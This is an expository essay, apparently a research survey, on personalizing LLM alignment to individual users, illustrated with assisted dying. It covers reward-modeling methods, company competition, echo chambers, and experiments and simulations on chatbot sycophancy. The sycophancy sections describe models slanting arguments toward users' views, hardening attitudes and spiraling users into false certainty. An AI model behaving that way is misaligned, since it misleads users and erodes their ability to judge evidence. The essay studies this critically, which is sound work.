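Users can choose a perspective by asking, for example, for the case against assisted dying, or by saving an instruction such as "advise me as a secular humanist would". The system can also infer a perspective from their past ratings and conversations. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes methods that need users to state their preferences from methods that infer them.

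The autonomy argument fully supports tuning a model to each user only when users choose the perspective themselves, because they don't choose their adviser when a system guesses their opinions. Wrong guesses also leave some users worse off, contrary to the claim that nobody loses. If a system guesses each user's camp correctly 90% of the time, five or six of the 55 supporters get Against, their last choice, whereas majority capture would have given them For.

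One practical reason to infer preferences is that people often find them hard to put into words, as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe*. Another is that users can easily notice and correct a wrong guess about length or tone. But a user who asks about assisted dying may never realize that the system tailored the answer. Gârbacea also warns that apparently harmless preferences about style and content can reveal political views or health conditions, so a system could infer someone's opinion on a subject they have never mentioned.

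If the system hides the setting it inferred for a user, the user's experience is the same as with unplanned mirroring. A developer who personalizes deliberately can at least show the user that setting and let them change it.

### Learning one person's preferences

Xie and colleagues write the personalized reward as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The goal is to give each user a policy that maximizes that user's average reward. Most users give far too little feedback to train a separate reward model for each of them, so many methods learn general patterns from all users and only a few numbers about each one.

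Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a latent variable z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. A network called an encoder reads several of the user's comparisons and estimates which values of z are likely. The reward model then scores answers for a given z:

P(A over B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

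Training maximizes

average of log P(the user's choices | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the encoder's estimate of z for this user, and p(z) is the prior, the distribution assumed for z before any comparisons. The first term favors values of z that explain the user's choices. The second keeps the estimate near the prior unless the comparisons justify moving away from it. Finally, the developer trains a single policy that takes z as an extra input.

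The method needs comparisons grouped by user, but no demographic information. It can also measure the uncertainty in its estimate of a user's preferences and use that to choose the next comparison. Comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards, so one user's rewards may come out much larger than another's and disrupt the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues keep the rewards within bounds to prevent this.

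Bose and colleagues use a simpler description, in which a user's reward is a weighted mix of a few shared components:

r(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + …

LoRe gives each user a set of weights on components shared by all users. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. LoRe first learns the components and the existing users' weights together. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and estimates only the weights.

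In an invented example with two components, the first favors answers that prioritize personal choice, and the second favors answers that protect vulnerable people. Learned components don't come with such clear labels. A new user makes four comparisons, on subjects such as gambling and motorcycle helmets. In each, the answer that favors personal choice scores two points higher than the other answer on the first component and two points lower on the second. With this user's weights, the overall gap between the two answers is therefore 2w₁ − 2w₂, which equals 4w₁ − 2 because the weights sum to 1.

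If the user picks the personal-choice answer three times out of four, the best-fitting weights give that answer a Bradley–Terry probability of 75%. That requires a gap of 1.10, so w₁ = 0.77 and w₂ = 0.23. Suppose For scores three points higher than Against on the first component and three points lower on the second. The predicted gap is then 3 × (w₁ − w₂) = 1.65, which gives an 84% chance that this user prefers For.

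| Personal-choice answers picked | w₁ | w₂ | Predicted chance of preferring For |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 84% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 16% |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 5% |

The user has expressed no opinion on assisted dying, and one different choice about helmets would have changed the prediction from 84% to 50%. After strong optimization from a neutral start, a model with the 84% estimate would argue for assisted dying almost every time, even to someone who takes a libertarian view of gambling but firmly opposes assisted dying.

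### Results for new users

Bose and colleagues tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries. They learned the components from 643 people, then estimated weights for another 643 using about four comparisons each. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted people's other choices.

| Method | Existing users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
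| Latent variable per user | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Weighted components (LoRe) | 71.0% | 71.0% |

Gaining ten points from four comparisons is impressive, but the method still gets nearly three choices in ten wrong. On a dataset of text summaries, 50 comparisons per new user raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 66.7%. The latent-variable method did worse than no personalization for new PRISM users, whereas Poddar and colleagues had reported gains of 10–25% over existing methods in their own language tests, so each group found that its own method did better.

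Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, work on a larger scale, with 1.3 million personalized preference examples (not users). They describe users along psychological and behavioral dimensions. One of their methods gives the model a description of the user directly, and the other first estimates the user's preferences. They report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods on four benchmarks, and say their approach works well with limited data about a user.

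Cost no longer seems to rule out giving each user a tuned model. Gârbacea points to S-LoRA, a system that can run thousands of small add-ons to a model, potentially one per user, on a single graphics processor.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more independent comparison of eight methods on three datasets. In the table, a pair counts as contested if any user disagreed with the others, and as highly contested if at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. The last column shows how often the majority's choice matched each user's own.

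| Dataset | Users | Contested | Highly contested | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (human ratings of summaries) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Where users disagreed strongly, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods, though this doesn't measure the benefit of personalization itself. On the summaries, where users mostly agreed, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. The most accurate method overall combined shared and individual information, and it beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%.

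But the method with the best average result wasn't the best for users in the minority. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. Pooled training failed to capture this user's preferences, the method that shared information between users captured them partly, and a separate model captured them well. Sharing information makes up for scarce data, but it also pulls an unusual user's model toward other users' preferences.

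Dong and colleagues tested how well methods adapt to a new user from 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. One method, trained beforehand to adapt to many users from small samples, performed nearly as well as models trained on each user's full data. Copying the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than no personalization. The users were synthetic and never changed their minds, so real people would probably need more comparisons.

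Personalizing a reward model can also weaken its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with the synthetic datasets but stayed largely stable with the summaries. The tests covered only the reward model, so they don't show how often a personalized chatbot would give dangerous answers. The drop also doesn't show that users wanted unsafe answers, since further training on narrow data can erode earlier abilities. It does suggest that developers should retest safety after personalizing a model.

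### Guessing from group labels

Bose and colleagues object to using a new user's religion, age or party to tune a model when the developer knows almost nothing else about the person, because predefined groups can overlook differences among their members.

Strong optimization makes this worse on disputed questions. Suppose 70% of a religious group opposes assisted dying, and the developer trains on the group's pooled comparisons. Majority capture would then recur within this smaller group. The model would treat every member as typical, so the 30% who support legalization would almost never hear their own view.

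A label that the user chooses doesn't raise the same problem. Someone who asks for a Catholic perspective wants to hear what Catholics typically believe, whether or not they are Catholic themselves. But assuming that everyone who mentions going to Mass holds those beliefs is stereotyping. Methods that tune a model to each individual reduce this risk, but they can still stereotype when they infer a user's opinion on one subject from choices on others, as the gambling and helmets example shows.

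### Competing companies

Everything so far assumes the developer wants to serve its users. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when AI companies pursue their own interests, as a drug manufacturer might with a model that advises doctors.

The paper analyzes a game in which each company first commits to how its model will converse. Each user then chooses a company, talks to its model and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. The companies care about the actions users take. A company can offer each user a different model in the personalized version of the game, but must offer everyone the same one in the anonymous version.

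Their main result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

- Each company's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action.
- Each user's payoff is a weighted sum of the companies' terms for that user, with no negative weights.

If either part holds only approximately, the guarantee is weaker. No single company has to share a user's goals, but some mix of the companies' different goals must match the user's. If every drug manufacturer wanted doctors to prescribe the most expensive drug, no mix of their goals would match those of a doctor whose patient needed the cheapest.

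Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, every user of personalized models does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the companies share. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning whenever no company could gain by changing its models while the others keep theirs the same.

The proof starts by assuming that a user does worse than that. Any of the companies could offer her the better model, and she would switch. Because the models are personalized, her switch would change only her own action. If no company makes the offer, then none would gain from it, so none of their terms for her would rise. Her payoff is a weighted sum of those terms, so it wouldn't rise either, which contradicts the assumption that the offer was better for her.

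Putting numbers into one of their examples shows what personalization adds. Two investors, A and B, must each pick one of 20 equally likely winners or abstain. Each gets 1 for a correct pick, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong pick. Both companies know the winner. The first earns 1/3 if A picks correctly and 2/3 if B abstains. The second earns 1/3 if B picks correctly and 2/3 if A abstains.

If each company must give both investors the same information, both companies can stay silent in equilibrium. The investors then abstain, and each company earns 2/3. A company that revealed the winner would lead both investors to pick it and would earn only 1/3. With personalization, the first company can tell A the winner and stay silent with B, and the second can do the opposite. Both investors then learn the winner, and each gets 1 instead of 0.1.

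Competition also works with a single public model if each company's payoff rises with its users' own payoffs and one way of conversing, such as revealing everything the company knows, is best for every user. Collina and colleagues call the requirement on payoffs Strong Market Alignment. It is harder to satisfy than the requirement for personalized models, and one new user with different interests can destroy the guarantee for everyone else. With personalized models, existing users keep their guarantees when such a user arrives.

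The researchers tested this with opinion survey data, treating American demographic groups as users and language models as companies. An answer's value to a group was the share of its members who chose it. Mixtures of models matched the groups' preferences better than the best single model did, and the fit improved as more models became available, though it remained worse for some groups. This makes the condition somewhat plausible, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst error, and the test measured average error. The models also weren't competing for users.

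The result applies less readily to assisted dying. The game assumes that users can tell which model serves them best, but someone who wants to think the question through may mistake agreement for good advice. The test goes further by assigning more value to answers that are more popular in the user's group, which comes close to defining good service as mirroring the group's views. The theorem also doesn't cover harm to other people, because each user's payoff depends only on her own action.

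### What users must still decide together

Personalization removes the need to combine users' preferences when an answer affects only the person who receives it. If one user likes short explanations and another likes long ones, both can have what they want, though the developer still has to learn each preference.

Even with personalized models, someone has to make several decisions about disputed questions for all users at once. One is what range of perspectives to offer, as with Overton pluralism. If a few users want an adviser that urges seriously ill people to die, the developer has to allow or forbid that perspective, and either decision applies to everyone.

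Some answers also affect people who aren't using the model. When a woman asks how to discuss assisted dying with her sick father, an answer that suits her may put pressure on him. A hospital that uses a model to write a patient leaflet needs one text for all its patients. And even if each of the 100 users likes their own adviser, they may all live under one law, and their separate answers don't settle what it should be.

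When the system knows nothing about a new user, a method with weighted components might start with the average weights of existing users. In the two-camp example, suppose one component scores For three points above Against and the other does the reverse. If supporters rely entirely on the first and opponents on the second, the average weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and For scores 0.3 points above Against. With a neutral starting model and only those two answers available, a model trained at β = 10 would argue For in 95% of conversations with new users. Majority capture would return for every user the system hadn't yet learned about. The developer could instead start with Both and ask which perspective the user wants, but the developer would still be choosing a default for everyone.

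The shared components also limit which views a user's model can represent, though this limit is less visible. If the only components are personal choice and protection, no weighting of them can represent the objection that officials shouldn't decide whose life is worth ending. If few existing users hold that view, training may never produce a component for it.

### Personalization within bounds

Many supporters of personalization accept that some model behavior should stay the same for every user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues discussed such limits in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). Gârbacea's version, "bounded personalization", sorts behavior into three categories.

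| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Suitable for personalization | Tone, length, format, language, level of expertise |
| Suitable only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable users |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, protection of third parties |

The safeguards include telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. When the system is unsure of a preference, it should ask the user.

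This also answers the objection that outsiders can't hold a company to account if every user has a different model, because auditors could check that the common rules hold across many user profiles. To enforce the rules, a developer could divide the reward into a universal part and a personal part, an approach Gârbacea mentions. Adding the two parts together would be risky, because a strong personal preference could outweigh the universal part. A filter that rejects answers that break the rules avoids this, provided it recognizes those answers.

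The framework's dividing line is less clear than it appears in the table. Gârbacea allows free personalization only for behavior that mainly affects the user, but a user's opinion on assisted dying can influence a vote or a relative's decision. Someone must also set the limits on personalization. Gârbacea proposes transparent deliberation with a right to challenge the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. That deliberation is itself a collective choice, so it would need a voting rule or some other way to settle disagreements.

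Assisted dying falls in the middle category, where the framework permits personalization without requiring it. A developer could let users save For or Against as a preference, show that choice in their settings, and offer the opposing case on request. Both versions would have to report the same evidence on whether safeguards work in places where assisted dying is legal, even when it weakens the case the user asked for.

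## Does personalization create echo chambers?

Even if personal models gave all 100 users the answer they prefer, they might leave the two camps worse informed or further apart. Even Gârbacea lists filter bubbles among the dangers. Eli Pariser popularized that term in 2011 for personalization that keeps showing people more of what they already like. An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly hear their own opinions repeated. The worry about chatbots combines four claims:

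- The model shifts its answers toward the user's view.
- The user then meets fewer opposing arguments.
- The user's view becomes more extreme or more certain.
- Society divides into camps that are further apart.

Good evidence shows that models shift toward their users, but it doesn't establish that this shift creates echo chambers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, for example, didn't test how the shift affects users. Someone can read a one-sided answer without believing it, or hear the other side elsewhere. A user who asks one-sided questions can also get one-sided information from a neutral model.

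### What users ask and what they see

Two experiments in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) examined users' questions. In the first, 115 Americans spent about 20 minutes researching and writing about a controversial topic, such as federal funding for sanctuary cities. Some used ordinary web search, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of articles, and the chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

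The researchers took the share of each person's queries that fit their existing attitude and subtracted the share that went against it. This difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links. The slant came from the users, who tended to ask a chatbot longer and more opinionated questions than they asked a search engine. However, they entered only three or four queries each, so the gap between web search and the chatbots amounts to about half a query per person.

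This slant had mixed effects. The essays participants wrote afterward were equally one-sided in all three groups, and their attitudes hardly changed. But when participants read two new articles, one from each side, chatbot users favored the article on their own side more strongly. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web search users.

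The model's selection of arguments also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, analyzed thousands of conversations in which people consulted a chatbot before making a decision. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, or about 62 for and 38 against in every hundred. That is a clear bias but far from an echo chamber. Whether it reduces a person's exposure to opposing arguments depends on what they would have done otherwise. They may hear objections they wouldn't have considered alone, but fewer than they would have heard from a friend who disagreed.

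### Whether users' views harden

The second experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* gave some participants a chatbot that favored their side and others one that opposed it. The chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral group, bringing the total to 223 people.

| Average result | Chatbot on the user's side | Neutral chatbot | Opposed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of queries that fit the user's view | 43 points | 16 points | 12 points |
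| Attitude change toward the user's own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Excess of supporting sentences in the essay | 52 points | 35 points | 16 points |

The agreeing chatbot made users' questions much more one-sided. It also moved their attitudes by about a quarter of a point relative to the neutral group, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between it and the other two groups. The opposed chatbot barely changed users' questions or attitudes, though it did make their essays more balanced. Users of the agreeing chatbot didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral group rated theirs.

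*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has much larger samples, with 3,285 people in three experiments. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Participants rated their position on gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare, and their certainty about it, before and after a short conversation. One group's chatbot was instructed to affirm their perspective, another's was instructed to question it, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

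Agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Because one-sided facts and validation usually occur together, the third experiment tested them separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for their side, and others only validated or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in extremity and certainty, whereas validation mainly increased enjoyment.

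The first experiment also included a chatbot with no special instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in this research had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot told to agree can harden views, but not that ordinary chatbots do.

An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that ordinary chatbots may reduce polarization. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, including ones about investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to a standard one, or after talking to one instructed to be more agreeable. The researchers defined polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

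The standard chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. Across the 30 decisions analyzed separately, the gap narrowed significantly in 10 and widened significantly in one. The more agreeable chatbot narrowed the gap less, so sycophancy did have an effect, but it still didn't widen the gap compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3% had expected the standard chatbot to polarize people.

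Their explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People already know many of the arguments for their own leaning, so most of what is new to them may come from the opposing arguments, even if those are a minority. Participants also became more confident in their decisions while their choices became more moderate, so confidence alone is poor evidence that someone is in an echo chamber.

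Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a standard chatbot with an even more agreeable one, which users found less useful and less enjoyable. These findings are compatible, since people may like some agreement without wanting as much as possible.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers' explanation is that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. That fits the finding that one-sided content changes beliefs more than flattery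 does. But Conlon and Schwardmann object that the comparison was with a chatbot designed not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better without AI.

Most of these effects were measured in single short sessions. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) includes a three-week study, but it concerned close relationships, not political or moral opinions. If agreeable chatbots make friends seem like harder work, people might talk less to those who disagree with them and so encounter a narrower range of views. This is plausible but still needs a direct test.

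The results suggest that deliberate personalization is riskier than an ordinary chatbot. A standard model gives users a biased mixture of arguments, which seems to moderate their choices in short sessions. A model that always argues the user's own side supplies one-sided facts, like the chatbots that hardened users' views.

### How a feedback loop could lock in a belief

Repeated conversations could have stronger effects than a single one because of feedback. A user states a view, the model learns it and repeats it with supporting arguments, and the user states it more confidently the next time. The loop can run within one conversation, or through training if developers tune the model on the user's reactions. Mathematical studies of both versions show what could happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it happens to people.

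Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a single conversation. Their setup can be applied to a factual question in the assisted-dying dispute, such as whether safeguards against abuse work. Suppose they do, but a user starts out only 50% sure of it. In each round she states an opinion, chosen with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion she just stated.

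The user assumes that the model is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, so each report multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If one side gets 12 more reports than the other, its odds reach 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, and she is over 99% sure that side is right.

She can reach the wrong conclusion this way even if the model never says anything false. When she says that the safeguards fail, a sycophantic model can support her with a true report unless both pieces of evidence point to the truth. It can do this 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial model. The table shows what happens if the model is sycophantic in only some of its answers.

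| Share of answers that are sycophantic | Chance that the next true report supports her false opinion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 100% | 64% |

A user who is nearly certain of a false opinion will state it almost every time. If more than about 42% of the model's answers are sycophantic, the next answer is then more likely to strengthen her error than to correct it. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models.

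The researchers simulated 100-round conversations and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the false belief. With an impartial model, almost none did. With a model that always agreed and could invent evidence, half did and the other half became equally sure of the truth, so users who began with identical beliefs ended up with opposite ones. Restricting the model to true statements made false certainty less common but didn't prevent it. Making users aware that the model might be sycophantic didn't prevent it either.

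These users have no other source of information, which makes them far more vulnerable than most people. The model also assumes that the question has a factual answer, so it applies to claims about safeguards but not to how someone weighs autonomy against protection. Chandra and colleagues built the model to explain cases in which chatbot users became convinced of outlandish beliefs. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, but that count doesn't show how common the problem is.

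An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a similar mechanism on people trying to discover the rule behind number sequences. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and a user guesses "even numbers rising by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both, so it can't expose the error, but 3, 7, 40 can because it fits only the true rule. Random sequences that followed the true rule showed participants examples that contradicted their guesses, while a sycophantic AI that drew its examples from those guesses never did. The paper concludes that choosing examples this way can make people strongly committed to a belief on little evidence.

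The loop through training involves many users at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models N − 1 people and one language model, all estimating the same unknown number. Each makes independent measurements. The language model also learns from each person's current belief, with weight λ₁, and each person learns from the language model's belief, with weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable as one's own.

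The problem is double counting. People take the model's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. Each time a belief goes around the loop, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is below 1, the recycled evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group locks in to a wrong value. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

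Qiu and colleagues say that personalization only shrinks the echo chamber, from one that contains everybody to one for each user. Their formula is more favorable to personalization. With one person and one model, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires λ₁ × λ₂ to exceed 1, which means at least one of the two must trust the other more than itself. Most people might not trust a chatbot that much. But a model that strongly mirrors its user could have a λ₁ of 2, and lock-in would then require a λ₂ of only slightly more than 0.5.

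The theorem implies that a locked-in group won't settle exactly on the truth, but it doesn't specify how far off the group will be. It also omits ways of exposing errors, such as fact-checking, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge could pull the system away from lock-in. With one shared model, the population agrees on the same mistake rather than splitting.

The same thing happened in their simulation, where GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority who learned from them. The simulated people started in two camps on the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and after 200 rounds they had almost the same opinion.

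Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. They also found that diversity sometimes increased over time. These findings are rare field evidence, but they are weak evidence about beliefs because a new version can attract different users or tasks, and the concepts in a message don't show what its author believes.

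### Whether society divides

Even if agreeable models harden individual views, the effect on society could be small. In the experiment with biased chatbots, attitudes moved by 0.27 points on a six-point scale. If both camps in a dispute moved that far in opposite directions, the gap between them would widen by about half a point. The experiment couldn't show whether such a shift lasts or grows with repeated use, or whether other influences cancel it.

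Research on social media and recommender systems, which personalized what people see long before chatbots did, gives no clear answer either. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments that found echo-chamber effects, studies that found the opposite and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion. One of the skeptical studies, a 2018 British survey by Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, found that people with an interest in politics or a varied media diet tended to avoid echo chambers. A varied media diet should also protect chatbot users who read news and talk to other people, but it protects them less if they start using a chatbot to look everything up.

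Part of the difficulty is measurement. Someone who watches only thrillers may be stuck in a filter bubble or may simply like thrillers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, therefore ask how much a recommender's suggestions broaden when a user tries to explore. They simulate the same users twice with a language model, once as people who deliberately choose unfamiliar items and once as people who rely on the system and their existing tastes. Their measure, Bubble Escape Potential, is

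number of categories shown to exploring users / number shown to passive users

A low score means exploring makes little difference. In tests on film and book data with 200 simulated users, more accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. On the film data, for example, an accurate system scored 1.24 and random recommendations scored 1.35.

The ratio can mislead, however. Random recommendations don't respond to what users do, so they presumably score 1.35 because exploring users browse more. Feng and colleagues also report that replacing up to 30% of the recommendations with random items lowered the score, and conclude that mild randomness doesn't help people escape. But suppose exploring users see 12 categories and passive users see 10, for a score of 1.20. If random items add four categories for everyone, the score falls to 16/14 = 1.14, although both groups now see more. This property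 of the ratio may explain at least some of their result.

Chatbots can also bring political opponents closer together. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats tried to learn how Republicans think about environmental policy by talking for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. A comparison group debated whether cats or dogs are better. The paper finds that such contact reduces hostility toward the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar benefit when a chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or by agreeing with one from the other party.

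The form of the conversation also matters. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued for or against their own position with a GPT-5.1 chatbot, typically for about 16 minutes. Their attitudes toward the other side changed differently depending on whether the chatbot tried to win the argument or looked for common ground.

These trials show that AI conversation doesn't have to divide people. They don't predict what personal models will do, because the researchers chose which AI participants talked to. When Rathje and colleagues let people choose, they consistently picked the chatbot that agreed with them.

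### The opposite danger from one shared model

Avoiding personalization also carries a risk, because a single model that advises everyone may make their opinions more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 relied heavily on the model to write, and the rest used it for information or advice, or not at all.

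The heavy users' essays took no side 68.9% more often than those of people without access. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 17% or from 30% to 51%. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it.

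The experiment doesn't prove that the model caused the neutrality, because participants chose how heavily to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The study also covered only one question. The finding still matches the hedged answers that a model trained to compromise would produce, but it concerns only what people wrote, and someone can submit a neutral essay while holding a firm view.

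A second test avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues asked three language models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and shifted the essays in a common direction, often toward support for self-driving cars. This sometimes happened even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. So a shared model can move people toward one side instead of making everyone neutral.

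Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's choices moved closer together, which is also a kind of homogenization. When a question has a correct answer, this is an improvement. On assisted dying, convergence would be welcome if users changed their minds after hearing good arguments they had missed, but less welcome if it happened because millions of people heard the same few arguments from the same source. Measuring the distance between their opinions wouldn't show which had happened.

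A developer can end up with both division and sameness. If every supporter of assisted dying gets the same supporting essay and every opponent gets the same opposing one, opinions become more uniform within each camp while the camps stay as far apart as before.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A common proposal is to personalize a model's style but not its substance. The best support for this is the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable and one-sided facts mainly changed beliefs. A model could therefore be equally warm to both camps while giving them the same arguments. But warmth may still affect trust. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes toward self-driving vehicles, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI but left attitudes largely unchanged. Higher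 trust could make later one-sided answers more persuasive.

Style and substance are also hard to separate completely. If a supporter of assisted dying asks for answers under 50 words, the model has to leave something out, and if it has learned the user's opinions, it may leave out the opposing case. A developer could prevent this by requiring short answers to keep the best argument from each side and cut detail instead.

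Other safeguards have weaker support:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | No effect on one-sided questions in *Generative Echo Chamber?* |
| A chatbot that disagrees | Lowered extremity and certainty in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but users thought it biased and avoided it |
| Only true statements | Reduced false certainty in Chandra and colleagues' simulations without preventing it |
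| Warnings about sycophancy | Also reduced but didn't prevent it in those simulations |
| Some random recommendations | Lowered Feng and colleagues' escape score, perhaps because of how they calculate it |

Warnings may work even less well on real users than on ideal ones. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral.

Feng and colleagues' idea of testing how easily people can leave a bubble would suit personal chatbots, with some changes. A tester could set up two simulated users with the same saved preference for arguments in favor of assisted dying. One would ask only follow-up questions, and the other would ask for the best case against it. The tester would count how many distinct opposing arguments each user received and report both numbers, not just their ratio. Opponents of assisted dying could then judge whether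 they would make those arguments themselves.

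## Setting the model's conduct on disputed questions by principle

In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people preferred chatbots that hardened their views, and considered those chatbots unbiased. A developer who trained on those people's feedback would learn what they enjoyed, but not whether the answers were true or fair to the other side. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that users' reactions are the wrong source for a model's stance on disputed questions. They want developers to state a standard of conduct, defend it in public and train the model to follow it.

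In the two-camp example, the standard might be to present both cases unless the user asks for only one. The 55 supporters of legalization might still prefer For, but neither their ratings nor a shift in opinion from 55–45 to 95–5 would change the standard.

### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize the assumption that an AI system behaves well if it satisfies people's preferences. They argue that people form preferences from deeper values, reasons and social norms. A preference is therefore a fallible clue to what someone values.

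Some preferences rest on mistakes. A user may like an answer because she wrongly believes that safeguards against abuse always work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept aiming for what she would want if she knew more as a partial solution. This doesn't help when preferences have adapted to bad circumstances, a problem they take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A patient who has only had poor pain relief may come to prefer an early death without believing anything false. A model that optimizes for what people want now may also change what they want.

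Other preferences concern people who aren't giving the feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle what the copyright holders are owed. Similarly, if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. One option is to give more weight to the people a harm would affect most. On assisted dying, though, terminally ill people who want the choice and disabled people who fear pressure could both claim to be the most affected.

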